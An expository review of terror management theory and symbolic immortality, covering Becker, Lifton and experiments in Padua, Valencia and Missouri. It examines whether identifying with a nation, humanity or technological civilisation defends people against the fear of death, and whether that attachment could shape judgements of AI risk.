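# Identifying with humanity or a technological civilisation as a defence against the fear of death

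## The fear of death and the idea of living on through something larger

Terror management theory, a theory in social psychology, holds that culture, self-esteem and group membership serve partly to control the fear of death. If this is right, people who feel strongly attached to a nation, to humanity or to the advance of science and technology draw some comfort from expecting these things to outlast them. The American psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon began publishing the theory in 1986. A large experimental literature supports it, but it is still a hypothesis and has serious critics, some of whom point to experiments that other laboratories could not repeat.

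Psychologists call the fear of death "death anxiety", meaning distress about one's own death and dying. A person may feel this distress consciously, or a researcher may infer it from the person's behaviour. The theory relies heavily on inference, because most people don't feel afraid of dying on an ordinary day.

People have hoped for two kinds of immortality. Literal immortality is the person's continued existence, whether in an afterlife, through medicine that stops ageing or by uploading the mind to a computer. Symbolic immortality is the sense of living on through something that outlasts one's body, such as children, works or a group. Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski (2015) open the chapter *Symbolic Immortality* of *The Worm at the Core*, their book for general readers, with the poet John Keats, who wanted both. As a young man Keats predicted that he would be among the English poets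 after his death. Dying of tuberculosis at twenty-five, he lost that confidence and asked for a gravestone without his name. In one of his last letters he asked whether there was another life, and concluded that there must be. Solomon and colleagues think most people would choose the literal kind if they had to pick one, and they cite Woody Allen's remark that he would rather become immortal by not dying than through his work. A religion can offer both. *Literal vs. Symbolic Immortality*, a set of three studies from North Dakota State University, defines the literal kind as conscious life after death and the symbolic kind as the survival of the essence of one's self or identity.

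### Becker and the hero system

The theory derives mainly from Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death* (1973), a work of synthesis that reports no experiments. Becker argued that the fear of death is "a mainspring of human activity", and that much of this activity aims to deny that death is the end. He was an American cultural anthropologist who drew mainly on psychoanalysis, above all on Otto Rank, a member of Freud's early circle. Becker died soon after the book came out, two months before it won a Pulitzer Prize.

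Becker's argument starts from biology. Animals survive because they react to danger with fear, and humans, born helpless, have more to fear than most. Becker took from the psychoanalyst Gregory Zilboorg the idea that the fear of death is the emotional side of self-preservation, so it must always be at work somewhere in the mind. Because a person who felt this fear all the time could not function, Becker argued that people repress it, constantly keeping it out of consciousness without noticing the effort. As a result, they can say that they will die while living as though they did not believe it.

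Becker needed a premise about self-esteem, in addition to repression, to explain culture. Human beings judge their own worth through symbols, such as a name, a title or what other people think of them. Worth of this kind is not limited by the body, since a reputation or a cause can spread across continents and last for centuries. People can therefore try to live on through symbols even though their bodies must die.

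Becker called every society a "hero system", a structure of roles, customs and rules within which people can earn the feeling that they count. The heroism may be grand, and here he named Churchill, Mao and the Buddha, or it may be the low-key heroism of a coal miner or a peasant who brings a family through hunger and disease. In either case, people serve the system in the hope that what they make will "outlive or outshine death and decay". His examples of what they make include totem poles, cathedrals, skyscrapers and families that span three generations.

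Becker thought it made no difference whether a hero system was magical and religious or secular, scientific and modern, since both give people a way to earn a sense of lasting importance. In this sense, he considered faith in science, money and goods a religion, which also assures people that human beings matter more than other animals. In Becker's view, an engineer who sees her work as a small part of the long advance of technology would be in the same position as a mason who cut stones for a cathedral he would never see finished.

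Becker also considered the arguments against his view fairly. Children have no idea of death until the age of three to five, and may not grasp that it comes to everyone until nine or ten. Some psychiatrists concluded that the fear of death is not natural and that bad experiences with parents create it. Most adults also seem to outgrow their childhood nightmares and live fairly cheerfully. Becker replied that repression would produce the same appearance of calm. He then conceded that this reply was unfair, because anyone who can explain an absent fear as a repressed one will "always hold the trump card". He sided with those who believe the fear is universal, but acknowledged that the question might never have a clear answer.

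### Lifton's five modes

Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist who had interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bomb, wrote about the same subject with less emphasis on terror. In Partisan Review, he described a need, in the face of death, for an inner sense of continuity with what came before one's life and what will follow it. He called this a sense of symbolic immortality, and Lifton (1970) distinguished five modes of it.

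In the biological mode, people live on through their children and grandchildren. In the creative mode, they live on through books, discoveries, teaching and any other influence they expect to last. The theological mode covers belief in an afterlife and other kinds of spiritual victory over death. Some people instead identify with nature, which they see as limitless in time and space. Lifton's remaining mode is experiential transcendence, a state of feeling, classically associated with mystics, so intense that time and death seem to disappear for a while.

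An afterlife, which belongs to the theological mode, is literal immortality in the sense given above, although Lifton classes it as symbolic. The mystic's experience has its whole effect in the moment, so it doesn't need anything to last. Only the biological, creative and natural modes depend on something in this world continuing after the person has died. Lifton thought that history had generally moved toward these worldly modes, from magic to the supernatural and then to nature and humanity. He considered Darwin's theory a turning point because it shifted attention from the theological mode to the biological one. Cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, went against this trend. It was already under discussion in 1970, and he saw it as a return to the most literal quest for immortality.

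Nations and the human species fall mainly under the biological mode in this list, if that mode is extended from descendants to a wider community of descent and culture. *The Broken Connection (Robert Jay Lifton)*, an online summary of the book in which Lifton later developed the theory, calls the mode "biosocial" and includes family, tribe, organisation, nation and species in it. The extension makes sense for a childless patriot, who can feel that "his people" will carry on even though his own line will not. A technological civilisation is harder to classify because it consists both of people, which suggests the biological mode, and of accumulated inventions and knowledge, which look much more like the creative mode. Someone could care about the knowledge and hardly at all about who inherits it.

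Solomon and colleagues treat the nation as a separate route to symbolic immortality, alongside family, fame and wealth. They write that people who think of themselves as Egyptian, Mexican or Nigerian can feel part of a stable community with a common past and destiny. They call this "collective immortality", a phrase they take from Rank. Their examples show how important the future is to this idea. Cicero claimed that nobody would die for his country without the hope of immortality, and Chinese Communists wished in a slogan that the revolutionary regime would stay red for ten thousand generations. A group could hardly offer this kind of immortality if people expected it to vanish next year. For this reason Lifton worried about nuclear weapons, which he thought called every mode of symbolic immortality into question.

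Lifton and Becker disagree about whether the idea of living on through something larger is self-deception. Lifton accepted that a sense of immortality can mix with denial, but he thought it was much more than that. In a 1979 passage that appears in the encyclopedia entry *Immortality, Symbolic*, he went further and called the sense of immortality perhaps "the most authentic psychological alternative" to denying death. Solomon and colleagues are closer to Becker. They describe the beliefs people use to manage their terror, particularly supernatural ones, as a defensive distortion of reality. Someone who identifies with humanity can accurately notice that human life will continue after his death and take comfort from this without deceiving himself, but on Becker's account the comfort depends on not examining it too closely.

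### From Becker to a theory with predictions

Becker stated his thesis in a way that no observation could count against. Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon kept its core and tried to work out what else must be true if it was right.

According to terror management theory, humans share other animals' drive to stay alive but, unlike them, are intelligent enough to know that they must eventually die. This conflict creates a potential for paralysing terror. *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues, 1990) proposes that this potential put pressure on human cultures as they evolved, so that a culture could survive only if it gave its members some means of managing the terror. The paper adds that culture surely has other functions too.

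The protection has two parts, which psychologists call buffers. One is faith in a cultural worldview, a shared picture of reality that gives life order and meaning, sets standards of value and offers some prospect of literal or symbolic immortality. The other is self-esteem, which here means the belief that one meets or exceeds those standards. Because the standards depend on the worldview, a monk and a stockbroker may think equally well of themselves for different reasons.

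A worldview of this kind is fragile because people can't check most of it directly and rely on agreement instead. A belief seems like a fact about the world when others share it, but begins to seem like a local habit when others reject it. Greenberg and colleagues use this to explain why people like those who resemble them and dislike those who differ. The existence of people with a different religion or politics is evidence that one's own worldview might be mistaken, which weakens its protection against fear.

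Three hypotheses follow, and researchers have tested each many times. The best known concerns reminders of death, called mortality salience manipulations. If the worldview and self-esteem protect people from the fear of death, then reminding people of their own death should increase their need for both, making them warmer toward those who support their worldview and harsher toward those who attack it. According to the anxiety-buffer hypothesis, people whose self-esteem is high or has just been boosted should show less anxiety under threat and less need to defend themselves. The third hypothesis concerns death-thought accessibility, which is how readily death-related words come to mind. If a buffer keeps thoughts of death out of mind, then damaging it should make those words come to mind more readily.

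None of these hypotheses requires participants to feel frightened. Greenberg and colleagues note that in earlier studies of their own, the death reminder had not changed participants' reported mood or physiological arousal. According to the theory, the potential for anxiety drives the defence, and a defence that works prevents the anxiety from arising.

The theory also separates direct (proximal) defences from symbolic (distal) ones. A direct defence deals with death as a practical problem. Someone who has just been thinking about dying may tell himself that he is healthy, resolve to exercise more or push the subject out of his mind. These responses come at once, while the thought is still conscious, and they make some sense as ways to put death off. A symbolic defence, such as condemning a critic of one's country, has no such logical connection with dying. According to the theory, symbolic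 defences appear mainly after the thought of death has left conscious attention but can still easily come back to mind.

Kelley and Schmeichel (2015), in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, describe an immediate response. They asked 118 students to write about either their own death or dental pain, then immediately offered them hypothetical choices between $50 now and a larger sum in three months. On average, students who had written about death were willing to wait for $66.67, while those who had written about dental pain wanted $72.84. Kelley and Schmeichel interpreted this greater patience as a direct and fairly rational response, but left open whether it would persist if the choices came some time after the writing.

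### The standard experiment

Most experiments on the theory use a similar procedure. Participants, usually students, come to a laboratory for what they believe is a study of personality. Their questionnaires include two open questions that serve as the death reminder. One asks them to describe "the emotions that the thought of your own death" arouses. The other asks them to write down, as specifically as they can, what will happen to them as they die and once they are dead.

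A control group answers parallel questions on another topic. Early studies often used food, while many later ones use dental pain because it is unpleasant, partly in the future and not fatal. If the death group behaves differently from the dental-pain group, the unpleasantness of the topic is less likely to explain the difference.

Researchers then give participants a mood questionnaire, a word puzzle or a dull passage to read. This delay follows from the distinction between direct and symbolic defences, since participants need a few minutes for death to slip from their attention.

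Some studies add a word-fragment test at this point. Participants complete a list of partial words, a few of which can form either a death-related or a neutral word. COFF_ _ can become "coffin" or "coffee", and SK_LL can become "skull" or "skill". The number of death-related words is the measure of death-thought accessibility. Solomon and colleagues describe an Israeli study that used a Hebrew version of such a test. Participants who had thought about having children produced fewer death-related words after a reminder of death, as one would expect if the prospect of children makes death less troubling.

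Finally, the researchers measure the outcome they expect the death reminder to change, such as a rating of a stranger, a punishment for an offender, a sum of money or a statement about one's country.

The third study in Greenberg and colleagues' 1990 paper used an early form of the design, without a separate delay task or a word-fragment test. The participants were 151 American psychology students, who were told the study was about personality and political attitudes. One group answered the two death questions, while the other wrote about the emotions that food aroused in them and how they behaved while eating. Everyone then read a one-page interview about the US political system that appeared to come from an academic journal.

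The researchers wrote three versions of the interview. In the favourable version, the speaker admitted inequality and mistakes in foreign policy but praised the country as a place for free thinkers. The mixed version gave the American system some credit but dwelt on the power of its elite and the country's selfish conduct abroad. The hostile version was nearly identical to the mixed one until its conclusion, which called for the violent overthrow of the government with help from foreign powers. The researchers also varied the speaker's identity, telling half the students that he was a Harvard professor with a Nobel Prize in political science, which does not exist, and the other half that he was president of the American Communist Party.

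After reading the interview, the students rated their own emotions and then judged the speaker, so at least a short time passed between the thought of death and their judgements. Three questions on nine-point scales measured how much they liked him, and three more measured how far they agreed with him. Each total could range from 3 to 27.

| Average rating of the speaker | Hostile interview | Mixed interview | Favourable interview |
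|---|---|---|---|
| Liking, after writing about death | 9.42 | 13.77 | 17.79 |
| Liking, after writing about food | 13.55 | 13.80 | 14.40 |
| Agreement, after writing about death | 10.96 | 16.14 | 20.54 |
| Agreement, after writing about food | 15.04 | 16.84 | 17.72 |

Students who had written about food liked the three speakers about equally. Those who had written about death liked the admirer of the United States far more than the man who wanted to overthrow its government, with a gap of more than eight points. Writing about death raised the admirer's ratings, lowered those of the government's opponent, and barely changed those of the mixed speaker. If it had made no real difference, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance less than one time in a hundred. The pattern held when Greenberg and colleagues controlled for the students' emotions, so a change in mood did not seem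 to account for it.

In one of the paper's two other studies, 46 students from Christian families rated a Christian and a Jewish student on a scale from 6 to 42. Without a reminder of death, they rated the two about equally, giving the Christian 27.73 and the Jewish student 28.86. With the reminder, the Christian's rating rose to 30.25 and the Jewish student's fell to 26.46. In the other study, students rated a partner whose opinions on everyday issues matched or clashed with their own. The reminder made students harsher toward a disagreeing partner only if they scored high on a test of authoritarianism, a trait that combines respect for authority with rigid and conventional views. The researchers suggested that less authoritarian students may count tolerance among the values they defend.

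Greenberg and colleagues were surprised that in the interview study, the students' liking for the speaker and agreement with him depended on what he said about the United States, not on whether he was a Harvard professor or a Communist leader. They concluded that how a person affects one's worldview matters more than group membership itself. In their account, the group matters chiefly because its members agree with one another and so keep a shared picture of reality believable. Lifton described a different benefit, which these experiments did not measure. Nobody asked the students whether they expected the United States to outlast them, or whether they felt that some part of themselves would last with it.

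## When attachment to a group counts as a defence against death

An American student who likes a speaker for praising the United States may simply agree with him. She may also feel that being American is part of who she is, or hope that something of herself will last as long as the country does. Only this hope would make her attachment a defence against death in Lifton's sense. Anyone testing the idea therefore needs a definition that separates such a defence from agreement and ordinary loyalty.

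Most psychologists start from the work of Henri Tajfel, who developed social identity theory with John Turner in the 1970s. The theory attributes much of group behaviour to people's wish to think well of the groups they belong to. In *I Belong Therefore I Exist* (2002), Castano, Yzerbyt and colleagues quote Tajfel's definition of social identity as the part of a person's self-concept that comes from knowing that he belongs to a group, "together with the value and emotional significance attached to that membership". Group identification is the strength of a person's tie to the group. Castano and colleagues measured it by asking Italian students how far they agreed with statements such as "I identify with Italians" and "Being Italian has nothing to do with my identity".

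### What identification is not

A person can belong to a group without feeling attached to it. A man can hold a passport and pay his taxes without thinking of his nationality as part of who he is. *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others’ political struggles* cites a definition that requires a person both to fall into a category and to feel that he belongs to it. The distinction matters most for humanity, because everyone falls into that category, so membership alone can't explain why only some people feel attached to the species.

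Caring about a group's members is also different from being attached to the group. A doctor can spend her career treating refugees without feeling that she is one of them, and a fervent nationalist can be indifferent to most of his compatriots. Attachment to the group can even work against its members. *Collective Trauma and the Social Construction of Meaning* (Hirschberger, 2018) describes studies of Israelis, Palestinians and Swedes. Participants who counted past and future members as part of their group were more willing to accept deaths among its living members if the group's interests seemed to require them.

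Someone who wants to leave a legacy wants something of their own to survive, such as a book or a bridge. Identification requires no such contribution, since a person can take comfort in the future of physics without having discovered anything. In practice the two overlap, because a legacy needs people to receive it. In *Awareness and Athanasia*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Scott (2019) describes symbolic immortality as depending on both, because people hope their contributions will persist and rely on a lasting culture to preserve them.

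Identity fusion, a felt merging of self and group, is harder to separate from identification. The American psychologist William Swann and the British anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse have studied it in people who take great risks for others. Swann and Talaifar (2018) trace the theory to the puzzle of bombers whose personal selves seemed to have fused with their group, "so even if they died, they lived on in the group". Researchers often measure fusion by showing participants a small circle for "me" and a larger one for the group, and asking how far the two overlap.

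In social identity theory, the personal self becomes less active when group membership becomes salient. Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2009) propose that in fused people the personal self stays active, so they feel they care as much about what happens to the group as about what happens to themselves. *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* adds that fused people have intense personal bonds with other members, feel they have some control over the group and tend to stay fused for a long time. Ordinary identification depends more on the situation, so an Italian may feel strongly Italian during a World Cup final but hardly at all while filling in a tax return.

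Researchers no longer restrict identity fusion to groups. According to *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, people can fuse with a single individual, a value or an abstraction, and researchers have studied fusion with humanity. A fused person might well expect to live on through the group, as the bombers seemed to. But the definition of fusion includes neither the fear of death nor the group's future, so evidence that someone is fused doesn't show that they are defending themselves against death.

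### Three conditions for a defence

Identification with a group is a defence against death if fear of death helps cause it, if it lowers that fear, and if it does so because the person expects the group to last.

An attachment to a group counts as a defence against death if fear of death is one of its causes, even if it has others. Most Poles identify with Poland because their parents did and because they grew up speaking Polish. If this identity also consoles a Polish man in hospital, that alone doesn't make it a defence, because fear didn't produce it. It becomes a defence if fear makes his attachment stronger.

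Identification doesn't count as a defence if it fails to lower the fear, as when someone joins a nationalist movement because he dreads dying but dreads it just as much afterwards. It also matters which fear one measures. Castano and colleagues distinguish a literal fear of death from a fear of annihilation, the total loss of one's identity. The survival of one's nation might make annihilation seem less complete, but it can't make dying less painful. A questionnaire mainly about the pain of dying could therefore miss a reduced fear of annihilation.

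The condition about lasting is the most demanding, because groups can reassure people in other ways. Company is calming in itself. A good group can also raise its members' self-esteem, and Sani, Herrera and Bowe (2008) acknowledge this route alongside their own in *Perceived collective continuity and ingroup identification as defence against death awareness*. Greenberg and colleagues held that the group matters chiefly for the agreement among its members, which would make identification only a by-product of the need for agreement. Castano and colleagues contrasted this with the possibility that the tie to the group protects people directly, by shifting their attention from a body that will die to a part of their identity that will not. They thought their results fitted this second reading especially well, but called the argument tentative.

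If the defence against death depends on agreement, a small sect with firm beliefs should protect its members as well as a great nation does, even if they expect the sect to die out with them. If it depends on permanence, the sect should protect them less well. Scott points out that most earlier studies gave only indirect evidence on this question, because they measured how strongly people defended their culture, not how long they expected it to survive.

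Believing that a group has lasted is different from believing that it will last. Sani and colleagues measure perceived collective continuity, the belief that a group keeps its culture and forms one connected history through time. Their statements include "Spanish people have passed on their traditions across different generations". Someone could agree with that and still expect Spain to dissolve into a European state within a century. A long past may make a long future seem likely, but because the two beliefs differ, Simić, Sacchi and Perugini (2025) have begun to study continuity into the future separately. A group must also seem real enough to last. Psychologists call this quality entitativity, the degree to which people see a group as one thing rather than a set of individuals.

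### Why a defence need not be false, harmful or unconscious

A person can take comfort in realistically expecting a group to outlast him, without believing that any part of him will survive in it. This comfort doesn't require self-deception, although the word "defence" suggests it and Hirschberger says that cultural worldviews offer a "comforting illusion" that part of the self will survive death.

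The same defence against the fear of death could lead to both contentment and violence. Sani and colleagues suggest that a buffer against this fear could explain why, in earlier research, people who saw their groups as continuous also tended to report greater well-being. Eurozine's *Political immortalism and its extremes*, an essay that applies Becker's ideas to recent politics, links the fear of losing a nation through which one hoped to live on to the appeal of the "Great Replacement" and the terrorism it has inspired. This conspiracy theory claims that elites are deliberately replacing white Europeans with immigrants.

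People can also use a defence knowingly. Sani and colleagues cite the Italian writer Primo Levi, who as a prisoner in Auschwitz thought about Dante and the days when he had studied him. Levi wrote that these memories restored a link with his past and strengthened his identity. Sani and colleagues take this as an example of someone using a lasting culture to shield himself from death. In the passage they quote, Levi writes about identity and oblivion but doesn't mention fear, so the example is suggestive at best. It does show that a person under threat of death can turn to his culture and be aware of what it does for him. Terror management theory predicts that symbolic defences mostly work outside awareness, but a defence doesn't have to be unconscious to count as one.

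### Five test cases

A mother would run into traffic to save her daughter. She cares about her daughter as a particular person and is probably also fused with her, since *Anti-social behavior and soccer identities* suggests that many people are fused with their families. Her attachment is not a defence against death, because she would love the child just as much if a doctor said the child would die first. Fear of death may still have influenced her decision to have children, since Sani and colleagues cite experiments in which people planned to have more children after being reminded of death.

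A soldier who dies for his nation seems to contradict the theory, since a man ruled by the fear of death should run away. Castano and colleagues answer that if he mainly fears annihilation, dying for a group that will carry his identity forward is a reasonable choice. This is possible, but there are good rival explanations. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* combines a mathematical model with studies of military veterans, football fans, twins and others, and concludes that shared painful experiences produce fusion, which can motivate people to fight and die for one another. *What Sustains Wars* likewise attributes fighters' sacrifices to fusion with a "family-in-arms" and to values they hold sacred. Almost half the frontline fighters in Libya's 2011 revolution felt more fused with their battalion than with their families. A battalion usually disbands when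 the war ends, so a man who dies for one probably isn't counting on it to last. A soldier's attachment to his nation is a defence against death only if believing the nation will live on makes him less afraid, and his dying for it doesn't show whether it did.

A scientist might expect everyone to forget her within a generation but trust that science will continue. Because she has no hope of a personal legacy, she would be the clearest example of symbolic immortality through a group. But her attachment to science might not be a defence, since curiosity alone could explain it. It would suggest a defence if her attachment grew stronger when she first thought seriously about dying, or if she would become more afraid of death on learning that all research would stop in thirty years.

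A believer in heaven may be devoted to his church and unafraid of death, but his identification with the church is a defence only if he takes comfort in the church's own future. His belief that he will survive in person may be a separate defence. Firm believers might therefore have less need for their nation to last, and *New study sheds light on the interplay between belief in an afterlife* (Dolan, 2021) reports experiments by Scott and colleagues that suggest this. Scott also offered a simpler explanation, that many religions teach people to care less about earthly things.

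The donor gives money to prevent human extinction because of the number of lives at stake, which is a sufficient reason whether or not she identifies with any group. The Eurozine essay would probably attribute her giving to fear of death, since it says that climate activists such as Greta Thunberg are driven by "none other than fear of death" and hope to live on through humankind. Its evidence is that they constantly speak of death and extinction, but anyone who believed that billions of people might die would do so, whatever their motive. If the number of lives is the donor's real reason, she should be as willing to save an equally large and happy civilisation on another planet, with which she shares nothing. If she would give only to save humans, attachment may be playing a part, although this would still not show that fear of death lies behind it.

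### The thesis as a chain of six claims

The thesis that fear of death draws people to humanity or technology, and so affects how they judge the dangers of AI, depends on six claims all being true. If each claim were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26 per cent. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others, so each needs its own test.

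1. Fear of death is a standing motive, active even when people are not thinking about death. Evidence against this would be that people who show no sign of the fear, on indirect measures as well as in what they report, form the same attachments just as strongly. If a defender replied that these people must be repressing it, the claim would again be one that nothing could refute, as Becker himself saw.

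2. Reminders of death raise identification with a group. Castano and colleagues and Sani and colleagues both report such a rise among students. Large, well-run experiments that found no rise, in people for whom the theory predicts one, would refute the claim.

3. Reminders have this effect because the group seems permanent. *Why Does Ingroup Identification Shield People from Death Anxiety?* proposes a sequence in which a reminder makes the group seem more continuous, then more real as a single thing, and so easier to identify with. The claim would fail if reminders drew people just as strongly to groups they expected to disappear soon. Identification might then still help with the fear of death, but through agreement or self-esteem.

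4. Identification lowers the fear of death. If researchers strengthened people's identification with a lasting group and found that neither their death anxiety nor their death-thought accessibility fell, this would count heavily against the claim. A mere correlation is weak support, because calm people may be more optimistic about their country as well as less afraid of dying.

5. The same holds for humanity and for technological civilisation. Nations have rivals, flags and a shared language, while humanity has no outsiders and a technological civilisation has no clear membership. If the effects appeared for nations but not for these larger attachments, the theory could be right about patriotism and wrong about them.

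6. The attachment changes people's judgements about AI risk. The claim would be false if people with strong and weak attachments judged the risk alike once one allowed for their knowledge and politics. Its defenders also have to say in advance which way the judgements should move. A person who needs humanity to last might dismiss the danger, work hard to prevent it or come to see AI as humanity's heir, and a theory that accepted any of these as confirmation would predict nothing.

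## Experiments on death reminders and group identification

The most directly tested claim in this chain is that reminders of death make people identify more strongly with a group. Castano and colleagues tested it on 48 Italian students, aged 19 to 33, whom they approached in the libraries of the University of Padua. Half wrote a short paragraph about the emotions that the thought of their own death aroused in them, and the other half wrote about the emotions they felt when reading a book. Everyone then filled in a second questionnaire, about Italy and Italians. Twenty statements, such as "Italians have a sense of common fate", measured entitativity, the extent to which the students saw Italians as a single entity. Six more measured identification with Italians. The students also rated Italians and Germans on ten traits, including "warm", "efficient" and "gourmet".

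Students who had written about death identified more strongly with Italians than those who had not, with average scores of 6.19 and 5.09. They also saw Italians more as a single real thing (5.40 against 4.77). Chance alone would produce gaps this large less than 5% of the time.

Students preferred Italians to Germans by 1.01 points after the death question and by 0.45 after the book question. The preference was larger in the death group because those students rated Italians at 6.70 instead of 5.88. They also rated Germans slightly higher, at 5.69 instead of 5.43, although a difference of that size could easily be chance. So the students seem to have valued their own group more without becoming hostile to another, whereas in Greenberg and colleagues' study of Christian students, the Jewish student's rating had fallen.

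The design had two weaknesses. Reading a book is pleasant, so the death group may have differed from the others only because its topic was unpleasant. Castano and colleagues reply that mood did not explain the effects of death reminders in earlier research, but they do not report measuring mood in Padua. They also mention no delay between the writing and the questions about Italy, so some students may have answered before reaching the stage at which, according to the theory, symbolic defences appear.

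### The experiment in Valencia

Sani and colleagues dealt with both problems. They divided 88 Spanish students at the University of Valencia, 71 of them women, into a group that wrote about death and a group that wrote about their next important exam. An exam, like the dental pain in other experiments, makes a fairer comparison than a book. The students then rated how strongly they felt each of 60 emotions, which checked their mood and gave the thought of death time to fade. Next they completed 18 word fragments, six of which could become death-related words. The death group produced 1.93 such words on average and the exam group 1.45, so the reminder had apparently worked.

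The students then rated statements about Spain from 1 to 7. Four statements measured their identification with Spanish people, and twelve measured perceived collective continuity.

| Average score | After writing about death | After writing about the control topic |
|---|---|---|
| Padua: identification with Italians | 6.19 | 5.09 |
| Padua: entitativity of Italians | 5.40 | 4.77 |
| Valencia: identification with Spanish people | 5.65 | 5.18 |
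| Valencia: perceived continuity of Spanish people | 5.27 | 4.93 |

In Valencia, students who had written about an exam already identified fairly strongly with Spain, and the reminder of death added about half a point on a seven-point scale. Both effects were of medium size, at around half a standard deviation.

Mood does not seem to explain the differences in identification and continuity, since the two groups reported the same levels of positive and negative feeling. The death group was more surprised, however, averaging 1.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.30 in the exam group. Sani and colleagues attribute this to the peculiar task and consider it safe to assume that the surprise did not affect the answers about Spain. They should have tested that assumption, but report no test of it. Relative to the spread of the scores, the groups differed more in surprise than in either identification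 or continuity.

The same laboratory has repeated the experiment at least once. In *Perceiving collective continuity*, a report to the British research council that funded him, Sani (2008) describes a second study that used the same procedure with 80 Valencia students. He writes that it confirmed the earlier results, but gives no averages. He had also measured the students' self-esteem two weeks beforehand. Students with high self-esteem too rated Spain as substantially more continuous after thinking about death, although their self-esteem should have buffered them against the fear of death and given them less need to see Spain as lasting.

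### Whether continuity drives identification

A group's permanence could matter in at least two ways. Thinking about death might make a nation seem more lasting, which would make it more attractive to identify with. Or people might first identify more strongly with the nation and then exaggerate its continuity, because they would rather identify with something lasting. Only the first sequence fits the claim that reminders of death draw people to groups because the groups seem permanent. Sani and colleagues believed their data supported that sequence.

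They used mediation analysis, a statistical method for testing whether one variable affects another through a third. It compares students who wrote about death with students who wrote about an exam but see Spain as equally continuous. If the death group still identifies more strongly, the reminder must also have worked in some other way. If the difference mostly disappears, the data fit a sequence in which the reminder affects perceived continuity, which then affects identification.

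In Valencia the gap did mostly disappear. The reminder's standardised effect on identification was 0.24, but it fell to 0.10, which could be chance, once the analysis controlled for continuity. The part of the effect that runs through continuity is about 0.09, found by multiplying the step from the reminder to continuity (0.29) by the step from continuity to identification (0.31).

The researchers then swapped the two variables to test whether the reminder affected continuity through identification. The reminder's effect on identification was 0.24 and identification's effect on continuity was 0.29, which gives an indirect effect of about 0.07. The reminder's remaining effect on continuity, 0.24, was still statistically significant. Sani and colleagues concluded that this "unequivocally demonstrates" that the effect does not occur through identification.

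The numbers are too close to support that conclusion. Sani and colleagues tested each indirect effect with the Sobel test, which divides the effect by its margin of uncertainty. A result of 1.96 or more is conventionally called significant, because chance would produce one that far from zero only five times in a hundred. The sequence they favoured scored exactly 1.96. The reverse sequence scored 1.76, which chance would produce about eight times in a hundred. If a handful of students had answered differently, the reverse sequence might have been significant and the favoured one not. A result just short of significance is also weak evidence that there is no effect.

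The direct and indirect effects of the reminder should add up to its total effect of 0.24, but 0.10 and 0.09 make only 0.19. The most likely reason is missing data, since the test on continuity seems to include 83 students and the test on identification all 88. If so, the reminder's effect on identification, which continuity was supposed to explain, was weaker among those 83 students than among all 88.

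More data of the same kind would not solve the main problem, which is that the researchers did not randomly assign who would see Spain as continuous. They did randomly assign who would write about death, so they can say that the reminder caused the changes that followed. But a student who felt warmly toward Spain for any reason might agree more readily with every favourable statement about it, which would raise both scores without either causing the other.

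Castano and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in a footnote. They had tested whether identification and entitativity mediated the effect of the death reminder on the students' preference for Italians over Germans. The Sobel results, 1.83 for identification and 1.71 for entitativity, both fell short of the usual threshold for significance. When the researchers removed what the two measures shared, neither mediated the effect; only the shared part did. The students' answers fitted two related ideas better than one, but the researchers could not tell from the data which of the two mattered.

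In *Why Does Ingroup Identification Shield People from Death Anxiety?*, Marina Herrera and Fabio Sani later tested the longer sequence from continuity through entitativity to identification. Their statistical analysis supported it, and neither self-esteem nor the need for closure (a dislike of open questions) altered the result. The sequence is plausible because a nation with a connected history is easier to think of as one thing. But three measures can be arranged in six orders, and a good fit for one does not rule out the others.

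The last step has better support than the others because researchers have manipulated entitativity directly. Castano and colleagues cite their own experiments, in which making a group seem more like a real unit raised identification with it, and making it seem less like one lowered identification. A comparable experiment on continuity would tell some participants that their group had a long future and others that it was about to dissolve, with and without a reminder of death.

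Surveys in Sani's report to his funder offer some indirect evidence. If people value a group because it extends their own existence, the link between continuity and identification should be strongest in those who care about extending it. Among 200 students in Dundee, the link was somewhat stronger in those who held self-transcendent values, but the difference was only marginally significant. Among 180 adults in Dundee and Edinburgh, concern for future generations made no detectable difference to the link. Continuity and identification rose together in both samples, but these are correlations, so it is uncertain which comes first, as it was in Valencia.

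Perceived continuity also responds to threats with no obvious link to death. Sani asked 51 Dundee students to imagine either being in distress and getting no support from the person they would normally expect to help, or having their bag snatched in the street. As he had predicted, students who were not especially troubled by losing familiar markers of their identity rated Scotland as more continuous after imagining the lack of support than after imagining the theft. A repetition with 46 students gave a similar but weaker result.

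Sani explains this through the psychologist John Bowlby, who argued that human infants survived by staying close to a protector, so that being let down by a loved one still feels like a threat to survival. On that reading, the finding fits terror management theory, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that people turn to something stable whenever they feel insecure, whether or not the insecurity is about death.

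### When people pull away from their group

In *To Belong or Not to Belong, That Is the Question*, Arndt, Greenberg and colleagues predicted that people reminded of death would pull away from a group that threatened their self-esteem, and tested this in three experiments. If people reminded of death wanted only permanence, they should instead hold on to the group whatever its reputation, because bad news about a group rarely changes how long it will last.

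One experiment involved 47 women at the University of Missouri. They expected to take a section of the SAT, the American university admissions test, and had to write their gender on its cover. Half expected the verbal section and half the maths section, which brings to mind the stereotype that women are bad at mathematics. Half of each group had earlier written about death, and the other half about dental pain. While supposedly waiting for answer sheets, the women rated their agreement with 16 innocuous statements, such as "I like poetry", and estimated what percentage of women would agree with each. The closer a woman's own answers were to her estimates, the more similar she took herself to be to other women.

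Among those expecting the verbal test, the death reminder raised this similarity score from 0.08 to 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match. It had no such effect among those expecting the maths test (0.19 after writing about death, 0.22 after writing about dental pain). The threat of the stereotype removed the increase in similarity to the group but did not cause a decrease. Arndt and colleagues concede that they did not ask the women about people in general, so some of the change might reflect feeling more similar to everyone.

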